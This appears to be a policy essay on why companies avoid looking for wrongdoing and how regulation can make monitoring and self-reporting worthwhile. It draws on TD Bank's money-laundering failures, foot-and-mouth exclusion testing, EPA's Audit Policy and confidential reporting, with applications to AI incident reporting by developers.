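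The clearest choice not to know concerned customers' money-laundering risk. In September 2019 a committee of executives learned that the bank had never assessed this risk for 1.6 million customers, according to FinCEN. A small sample suggested that more than 200,000 of them might be high-risk. The committee recommended against any special effort to assess them, partly because it would compete with other projects for resources, and discussed how to agree on what to tell regulators.

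In the worked example, suppose a report costs a bank nothing (R = 0) and finding laundering brings it no benefit (B = 0). Looking is then worth −1, the cost of the search, and not looking is worth 0 unless there is a penalty. So the bank doesn't look, even though it has nothing to fear from a report. Making reports safer wouldn't change its decision, but a fine of more than 50 for not looking would.

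### What enforcement achieved

TD had already paid $37.5 million in 2013 for failing to report about $900 million in suspicious activity connected with a fraud. In 2015 the OCC told it to monitor high-risk customers more closely. The bank told examiners in 2017, 2018 and 2019 that it was developing rules to do this, but it never introduced them. Regular inspections did little good while examiners accepted these assurances.

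Penalties against other banks did little to improve TD's monitoring. In February 2018, another American bank reached a settlement with the Justice Department, partly because it had stopped testing whether its alert thresholds were too high. The test checks whether the bank should have reported any transactions just below a threshold. TD's head of compliance told colleagues that TD did a lot of this testing, but TD had effectively stopped. Between 2018 and 2022, it tested only one of its roughly 40 American rules.

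The duty to monitor made the eventual case against TD easier to prove. In a civil case FinCEN has to show only wilful blindness or reckless disregard, not a bad motive, whereas recklessness was not enough in the fryer case. Nobody had to decide whether TD's executives were trying to avoid costs or reports, because the law required monitoring in either case.

It also allowed a penalty that grew with the length of the failure. Latham & Watkins' *Landmark Bank Secrecy Act Resolution Signals Increasing Focus* (2024) notes that the Justice Department used a rarely invoked power to charge up to $500,000 a day. The failures in the guilty plea lasted from January 2014 to October 2023, so that power alone would have allowed a fine of about $1.8 billion. The fines in Illinois's AI law are far smaller.

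Even so, the authorities took more than a decade to act on the gaps, and outsiders discovered much of the laundering. TD filed no report on one network until the police alerted it, after the network had moved nearly $120 million. FinCEN says its investigation didn't begin with a disclosure from the bank. TD nearly doubled its anti-laundering staff in the six months to May 2024, but only after it came under scrutiny. In December 2026 it was still fixing its American controls while focusing more on costs, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank* (2026).

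It is too early to tell whether TD's penalty has made other banks monitor more closely. In October 2026 American regulators fined American Express $350 million over alleged failures to detect and report $13 billion of potentially illicit activity, according to Law360's *Amex Fined $350M Over Anti-Money Laundering Lapses*. That month FinCEN also imposed a $1.2 billion penalty on Bank of America, the third-largest in Treasury history according to Brown (2026), *Bank of America hit with $1.2 billion penalty over money laundering allegations*. The alleged failures at American Express went back about a decade, so most of them probably happened before TD's guilty plea.

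According to Akiva's *Major U.S. Bank Hit With $1.21 Billion In Penalties*, Treasury found that Bank of America relied heavily on police inquiries and other banks' warnings to identify suspicious activity. A bank that waits for others to tell it about crimes is relying on them to do its own monitoring.

### Too many reports

Heavy penalties for failing to report can lead to too many reports. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Előd Takáts, 2011) models a government that relies on banks' reports to choose what to investigate and fines banks that fail to report laundering. If the fines are too high, banks report transactions that are barely suspicious, and the important reports get lost among the rest.

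Suppose a report costs a bank $50 to write. If the bank doesn't report a crime, there is a 5 per cent chance that the authorities will find out and fine it $1 million. Not reporting a crime therefore costs $50,000 on average, and the bank saves money by reporting any transaction with more than a one-in-1,000 chance of being criminal. If the fine rises to $10 million, the threshold falls to one in 10,000. In the extreme case, the bank reports everything, so the government learns nothing from the reports and the bank doesn't have to examine its transactions.

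American banks filed about 163,000 suspicious activity reports in 2000 and about 567,000 in 2006. Filings rose especially fast after 2004, when AmSouth, a bank in Alabama, paid $50 million in a case about unfiled reports. In 2023, financial businesses of all types filed about 4.6 million. Takáts argues that the evidence from the earlier period fits the model, but more reports could also mean that banks were finding more crime.

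In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, 19 banks had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed more than 640,000 reports. At the median bank, 4 per cent of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from the police. The group wants lighter rules, and the 4 per cent figure understates the reports' usefulness, because investigators can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. Still, it suggests analysts spend a lot of time on reports that nobody follows up.

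Takáts proposes lowering fines and charging banks a fee for each report, so that they report only when they have reason to. But lower fines also weaken the incentive to monitor, and a fee makes finding something to report more expensive. TD failed to file thousands of reports while the industry filed millions, so a country can have too many reports from some banks and too few from others.

The consumer product regulator's advice is "When in doubt, report", and according to Risk Management Magazine, many of the resulting reports lead to no corrective action. A system for AI incidents would probably start with far fewer reports, and an agency might reasonably prefer to receive some unnecessary ones at first.

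### Monitoring that finds nothing

A party can also satisfy a duty to monitor with checks that are unlikely to find anything. In August 2020 TD added Zelle payments to two rules designed for bank wires. The rules flagged accounts that received at least $10,000 or sent at least $9,000 in five business days. But Zelle limited each customer to $10,000 in any 30 days, so almost no Zelle activity could trigger them. In July 2021 the bank told its regulator that it was monitoring Zelle with these rules.

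Minimum test standards are meant to prevent this. New York's Part 504 rule requires tests of the whole monitoring system, from the incoming data to the alerts. It covers banks that the state supervises, but not national banks like TD. A regulator could also put disguised test cases through a system and count how many it catches. That would have exposed the problem with the Zelle rules immediately, and it works equally well for software that scans AI transcripts. Polinsky and Shavell question whether regulators know which tests to order, and their doubt still applies, since a standard written before Zelle existed wouldn't have covered it.

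A duty to search records can also encourage a company to record less. TD's software needed a code on each transaction to recognise its type, and 98 per cent of domestic electronic transfers lacked the necessary codes. In November 2019 staff updating the codes classed payments made through apps such as Venmo as "out of scope". The bank never created codes for them, so it had no specific rules for more than $100 billion of these payments, even though it hadn't deleted anything or ignored an alert.

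### Records, nil reports and audits

A record-keeping rule has to specify what a company must record and how long it must keep the records. New York's rule addresses what to record by including transaction codes in the tests. The medical device rules require a manufacturer to keep a file on each event, containing both the data and an explanation of how it decided whether to report, for at least two years or the expected life of the device, whichever is longer. This makes it harder for a company to avoid writing down an awkward conclusion.

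In October 2025, FinCEN and the US banking agencies told banks that no rule requires them to document a decision not to file a suspicious activity report. This reduces paperwork and perhaps some defensive reporting, but it leaves auditors with fewer records to check.

Nil reports, in which a party states at regular intervals that it has nothing to report, help distinguish a party with no incidents from one that has stopped looking for them. Polio surveillance uses a version called zero reporting, in which clinics report every week even if they have seen no cases of sudden paralysis. A clinic that has stopped looking for cases may also stop reporting, and officials can then ask why. The African meningitis counts did not have this check.

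A useful nil report from an AI developer would also describe the search for incidents, for example how many test runs the company conducted, how many it reviewed and how it reviewed them. A named executive who has to sign the report has a reason to ask whether the search happened. New York requires a bank's board or a senior officer to certify each year that the bank's monitoring complies with the state's rule.

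Outside auditors can check those statements, but only if they examine the system itself. For years TD's own assessments wrongly recorded that its software covered domestic electronic transfers, because nobody had tested which transactions the software examined. The bank's internal auditors found other serious problems, but management left many of them unresolved. Management would find it harder to ignore an auditor who can report directly to the regulator.

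The TD settlement also requires a search of old records. An independent consultant is examining transactions since 2018 that may have escaped monitoring, and must report by April 2027. TD must then file any missing suspicious activity reports. Under a rule like this, as long as the records still exist, a company that didn't look can't assume that an event will stay undiscovered after a few years.

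In the worked example, these measures raise either Fu, the penalty for not looking, or q, the chance of independent detection. The table shows how large Fu must be for the company to look and report when the penalty for concealment is 250.

| Change to the worked example | Fu must exceed |
|---|---|
| No change: outsiders discover a fifth of unreported hazards | 150 |
| Old records and outside audits raise that share to half | 30 |
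| Auditors catch a fifth of companies that didn't look, whether or not there was a hazard | 15 |
| Looking costs 3 instead of 1 | 250 |

The required fine falls most when companies are penalised for failing to look even if no hazard comes to light. Nine in ten companies that don't look have no hazard, so under the original rule they never pay, and the fine has to be ten times as large to have the same effect. Being able to penalise companies without a hazard is the main advantage of a duty to monitor over wilful blindness or imputed knowledge, which both apply only when there has been an undetected event.

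In the last row, looking costs more, as it did at TD, where each alert needed an analyst. Every one-unit increase in the cost of looking raises the necessary fine by 50 units. A regulator that adds tests and paperwork without considering their cost can therefore cancel out much of the effect of a heavier penalty.

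## Making it safer to look

The law itself creates some of the risks of looking for problems. Requesting a laboratory test can trigger restrictions before anyone knows the result, and a company that inspects its own factory may create evidence that a regulator later uses to fine it. Lawmakers can remove such risks instead of raising fines.

### Ruling out foot-and-mouth disease

Foot-and-mouth disease causes sores on the mouths and feet of cattle, sheep and pigs. The epidemic that began in Britain in 2001 led four countries to cull more than 6 million animals and cost 8 billion euros. Under EU law, once there is a formal suspicion, the authorities must quarantine the farm and others around it and ban the movement of animals over a large area, and they can kill animals before the test result arrives. In a country without the disease, a veterinarian who raises a suspicion will nearly always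 be wrong and may annoy the client.

*Non-discriminatory Exclusion Testing as a Tool for the Early Detection of Foot-and-Mouth* (Eschbaumer, Vögtlin and colleagues, 2020) gives examples of late or missing tests. In Canada's 1951 outbreak, veterinarians mistook the disease for a milder one and sent no samples to a laboratory for almost three months. In Germany, cattle with fever and sores on their tongues went untested for foot-and-mouth for more than three months, though they turned out to have a different virus. In 2001 a British pig farmer deliberately hid the disease, but fear isn't always the reason for failing to report. Sheep farmers who noticed lame animals in the same outbreak seem not to have realised what the lameness meant.

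Exclusion testing lets a veterinarian send in samples to rule out the disease without declaring a suspicion. The farm stays open, the government usually pays the laboratory, and the laboratory can also test for more common diseases. If the result isn't clearly negative, the laboratory forwards the samples to the national reference laboratory, and the authorities will probably declare a formal suspicion.

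Suppose a farm loses 10 in trade just by asking for a test, on top of the 1 it pays for the test. In the worked example, the fine for not looking would then have to exceed 650 instead of 150. Exclusion testing removes the extra 10 but not the loss that follows a positive result, so it helps a farmer who fears a false alarm much more than one who expects the virus. Many American dairy farmers with sick cows expected the virus in the summer of 2024.

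| Country | Arrangement | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Free exclusion tests since 2011 | 101 tests from January 2012 to February 2020 |
| Austria | Free exclusion tests since 2014 | Fewer than 5 cases a year |
| Germany | Regional laboratories since 2014 | 281 samples in 2014, 729 in 2016 |
| Belgium | Case by case | At most about 10 a year |
| Australia | A test doesn't automatically restrict the farm | 215 investigations in 2017–19 |

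The Belgian and Australian figures also cover diseases that look like foot-and-mouth. Eschbaumer and colleagues read the German rise as growing acceptance, because no similar-looking disease had emerged that would explain it, but they want many more tests. A field study found mouth sores in 1 per cent of sheep. At that rate, about 3,400 of Switzerland's 340,000 sheep would have sores, yet the country runs about 12 exclusion tests a year. Without the threat of quarantine, a farmer still has to notice the signs and call a veterinarian, who has to think of a disease they may never have seen.

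Several countries, including Britain, France and Argentina, refuse to offer exclusion testing. Eschbaumer and colleagues polled current and former chief veterinary officers and laboratory directors in South America and found strong disapproval. The main worry is delay, because a veterinarian who ought to declare a suspicion might instead send a sample for exclusion, which the laboratory would treat as a low priority. A false negative could also let the disease spread. Trading partners may object too, because countries that buy Argentine meat regularly review Argentina's records of suspected cases.

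Much depends on when a vague worry counts as a suspicion. In Austria, any veterinarian can request an exclusion test to rule out a disease, but a veterinarian who suspects the disease must notify the authorities. An official veterinarian then visits the farm and, if the signs are weak, can still send samples without restricting it. France leaves less to the practitioner, who can phone a central team at any hour and send photographs. The team decides whether the animals need a test. If they do, the farm is quarantined.

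Eschbaumer and colleagues had no proof that exclusion testing finds outbreaks of foot-and-mouth disease sooner. They wrote before the disease returned to Germany in January 2025, and outbreaks in disease-free countries had been too rare to provide much evidence.

Germany has combined exclusion testing with a duty to investigate. A cattle farmer who sees more cases of fever, a significant drop in milk or more deaths among young animals must consult a veterinarian to rule out foot-and-mouth disease. A similar rule could require AI developers to have an odd log entry examined, without the request alone counting as a belief that an incident has happened.

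### Why an audit can raise the expected fine

During a costly review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, the Coors Brewing Company discovered that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. It disclosed them, and the state's health department sought more than $1 million in fines. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, say the department would never have known of the violations without the company's review.

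They use a model to show why ordinary fines discourage this kind of search. Suppose a leak does $100,000 of harm. EPA has a 15 per cent chance of discovering it, or 30 per cent if the company has investigated, because an audit leaves documents and witnesses. With a fine of $333,000, a company that knows about the leak will pay $100,000 on average if it leaves the leak unrepaired, so it will make any repair that costs less than that. A company that hasn't looked will pay only $50,000 on average. If the repair costs $60,000, the company does better not to know, although the repair would prevent $100,000 of harm.

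Pfaff and Sanchirico would make the average fine equal the harm in both cases. Here that means $333,000 for a company that investigated and $667,000 for one that didn't. Regulators usually can't see who investigated, so they suggest using evidence that regulators do have:

- How the regulator found the violation. An incriminating internal document suggests that the company looked. Suppose such documents play a part in 70 per cent of cases against companies that investigated and 20 per cent of cases against those that didn't. A fine of one and a third times the harm where there is a document, and eight times the harm where there isn't, gives both kinds of company the right average. (The article prints the lower multiple as one-third, but its sums balance only at one and a third.)
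- Whether the company reported the violation. It pays $100,000 if it reports and $667,000 if EPA catches it. A company that investigated and kept quiet would expect to pay $200,000, so it reports.
- Whether the company left a worthwhile repair undone. The regulator adds a fine for any harm that the company would have fixed had it known. Criminal law usually treats a company more harshly if it knew about the harm, whereas this rule punishes it for not knowing.

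Each of these has practical problems. A company might report its smaller violations to keep inspectors away from the serious ones. The regulator also has to estimate how much an audit raises the chance of discovery, and companies are the main source of that information.

### EPA's Audit Policy

In 1991, EPA offered chemical makers capped penalties for old studies. Its Audit Policy, adopted in December 1995 and revised in 2000, applies more broadly, offering lower penalties for violations of federal environmental law. EPA divides a civil penalty into one amount for the seriousness, or "gravity", of the violation and another to recover what the company saved by breaking the law. A company that meets all nine of the policy's conditions pays nothing for gravity. One that meets the other eight but found the violation by chance, rather than through an audit or a compliance system, gets 75 per cent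 off the gravity amount. EPA also won't recommend criminal prosecution and doesn't routinely ask for audit reports, according to the law firm Goldberg Segalla.

The company must disclose the violation within 21 days of discovering it (the limit was ten days until the 2000 revision) and normally correct it within 60 days. It must also take steps to prevent a recurrence, cooperate with EPA, and disclose the violation before the government or someone suing the company has found it. According to EHS Daily Advisor, the 21 days begin once any officer, employee or agent has an objectively reasonable basis for believing there may be a violation. A manager therefore can't delay the deadline by declining to conclude that there was one.

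The policy offers less to companies that saved money by breaking the law. Suppose a factory saved $40,000 by not fitting a filter, and EPA would add $100,000 for the seriousness of the violation. If the company reports itself, it pays only the $40,000. If it says nothing and EPA has a 20 per cent chance of finding out, it expects to pay $28,000, so silence is cheaper. A company that forgot to file a form would pay very little if it reported the lapse, because it saved almost nothing.

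### When the law already requires the search

The Audit Policy gives no relief for violations that a company finds through monitoring, sampling or auditing that the law requires. A company shouldn't need a reward for doing what it must do anyway, but the exclusion works against a duty to monitor. If lawmakers make a voluntary audit compulsory, the company loses its relief for whatever the audit finds. Finding a violation then costs it more, so it has a reason to monitor poorly, as some air agencies may have done. Companies that already audit themselves also have a reason to oppose the new duty.

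Lawmakers could avoid this by punishing companies that don't look while still reducing the penalty for hazards that companies find and report themselves. In the worked example, if the law cuts the loss from a self-reported hazard from 50 to 25, the fine for not looking has to exceed only 25 instead of 150. However, lawmakers can reduce only the part of the loss that comes from penalties. A recall or a loss of customers would cost the company as much as before.

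Lower penalties may also give companies less reason to prevent hazards. Pfaff and Sanchirico's scheme avoids this by lowering fines for companies that investigate and raising them for companies that don't.

### Keeping audits secret

Many states went further than EPA. An audit privilege lets a company keep its environmental audit documents out of court and away from its opponents. An immunity law protects a company from penalties if it reports and corrects a violation. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) lists 26 states that had one or both by August 2001. Oregon passed the first privilege in 1993. Colorado, where Coors had its dispute, was among the 20 states with both.

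Under the Audit Policy, a company has to disclose a violation to get a lower penalty. A privilege protects the audit even if the company discloses nothing, so it makes both looking and concealing safer. In the worked example, it would encourage the company to look and then conceal what it finds, which helps the public only if the repair is worth making for the company itself. People harmed by the pollution may also lose the evidence they need to sue. EPA called laws creating such privileges "secrecy and amnesty" and threatened to take away the adopting states' authority to enforce federal rules.

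### What companies disclosed

By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities, and EPA cited these figures as proof its policy worked. Pfaff and colleagues examined case files from 1994 to 1999 and compared them with EPA's ordinary enforcement cases. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5 per cent of the violations disclosed under the Audit Policy, but only 17 per cent of those EPA found itself. The fines EPA would have imposed without any reduction were also lower in the Audit Policy cases.

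One EPA newsletter described 600 disclosed violations. In 511 of them, the telephone company GTE had failed to tell state agencies and fire departments about batteries filled with sulphuric acid. Such reporting violations can matter, because a firefighter might need that information, but companies rarely used the policy to disclose pollution itself.

The policy's terms probably explain part of this. It excludes violations that caused serious harm and those found through compulsory monitoring, and it still charges companies for what they saved by not complying. In 2008, EPA described many of the disclosures as minor paperwork problems, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists. In August of that year, EPA began encouraging companies to audit facilities they had recently bought. A new owner may have less to fear from an audit because it can blame the previous owner for much of what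 it finds.

### Who disclosed, and what happened next

Leniency seems to work best alongside a threat. Toffel and Short (2007), in *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?*, summarise their earlier finding that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if EPA had recently inspected them, taken enforcement action against them or targeted them in a special programme. One such programme urged small steel mills to report violations before EPA and the states increased inspections. Not every study has found this link with inspections and enforcement.

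A facility that discloses a violation may keep looking for others, or it may have reported one problem to improve its reputation. Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, tested this with data on 19,986 facilities, 688 of which had disclosed violations. They matched each of the 688 with facilities in the same industry that had the same record of inspections, violations and enforcement over the previous two years. Then they compared how often the two groups accidentally released toxic chemicals, such as from a ruptured tank, including only facilities that had to report such releases.

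| Change after disclosure, relative to similar facilities that didn't disclose | All | Clean record | Poor record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental toxic releases | −20% | −23% | −7% (not significant) |
| Inspections | −17% | −23% | No significant change |

The fall in releases is about 0.35 fewer a year, from an average of 1.7. Releases are a better measure here than recorded violations, which can fall just because inspectors visit less often. But facilities report their own releases, and those that chose to disclose may already have been planning to improve. Matching facilities on past records can't rule that out. The difference between facilities with clean records and those with poor ones is also uncertain (p = 0.06).

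In the published version of the study, Toffel and Short (2011) again found that facilities improved after disclosing and that regulators shifted their attention elsewhere. *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing*, a study of hazardous-waste facilities, is less reassuring because it found that inspections fell more for facilities with poor records. If so, some facilities may disclose a minor violation to keep inspectors away.

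### Serious harm and repeat offenders

A lenient rule could let a company poison a river, report itself, avoid most of the penalty, and then do it again. The Audit Policy therefore excludes violations that caused serious actual harm or may have presented an imminent and substantial danger. It also excludes violations similar to others at the same facility within the past several years. Toffel and Short's 2008 results give some support to the rule on repeat violations, since facilities with poor records showed no clear improvement after disclosing.

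The exclusion for serious harm is harder to get right. A company that suspects a dangerous leak can't count on relief if it investigates, so the policy does least to encourage the searches that matter most. If EPA dropped the exclusion, more companies might investigate, but some that had done great damage would pay much smaller fines. Pfaff and Sanchirico's approach would keep the full fine for companies that investigated and set a higher one for those that didn't.

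### Reports without names

Confidential reporting can protect a party from publicity, lost customers and sometimes punishment. In American aviation, pilots and others can report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which isn't their regulator and removes their names before sharing the reports. The system began in 1975, but in 2004 congressional auditors found that neither NASA nor the aviation regulator had a formal programme to measure the system's overall effectiveness, as Toffel and Short note.

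If even the regulator doesn't know who sent a report, as with the anonymous tests proposed for dairy herds, it can't deal with the problem at its source. If the regulator instead receives the names and publishes only totals, it can act on a report, but customers can't avoid the company responsible, somebody living near a leak may never hear about it, and outsiders can't check whether the regulator followed up.

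Totals, like nil reports, are more useful when published with a description of the search. Every quarter, Australia publishes a count of its tests to rule out foot-and-mouth and similar diseases. One issue from 2018 lists 20 investigations in cattle, six in sheep, two in goats and one in a camel. The counts don't identify the farms that asked for a test.

Combining reports hides much less about each company when only a few companies send them. Suppose three frontier developers report nine incidents in total. A developer that reported two knows that the others had seven. If one of the other developers has publicly said it had none, the first can work out that all seven happened at the third.
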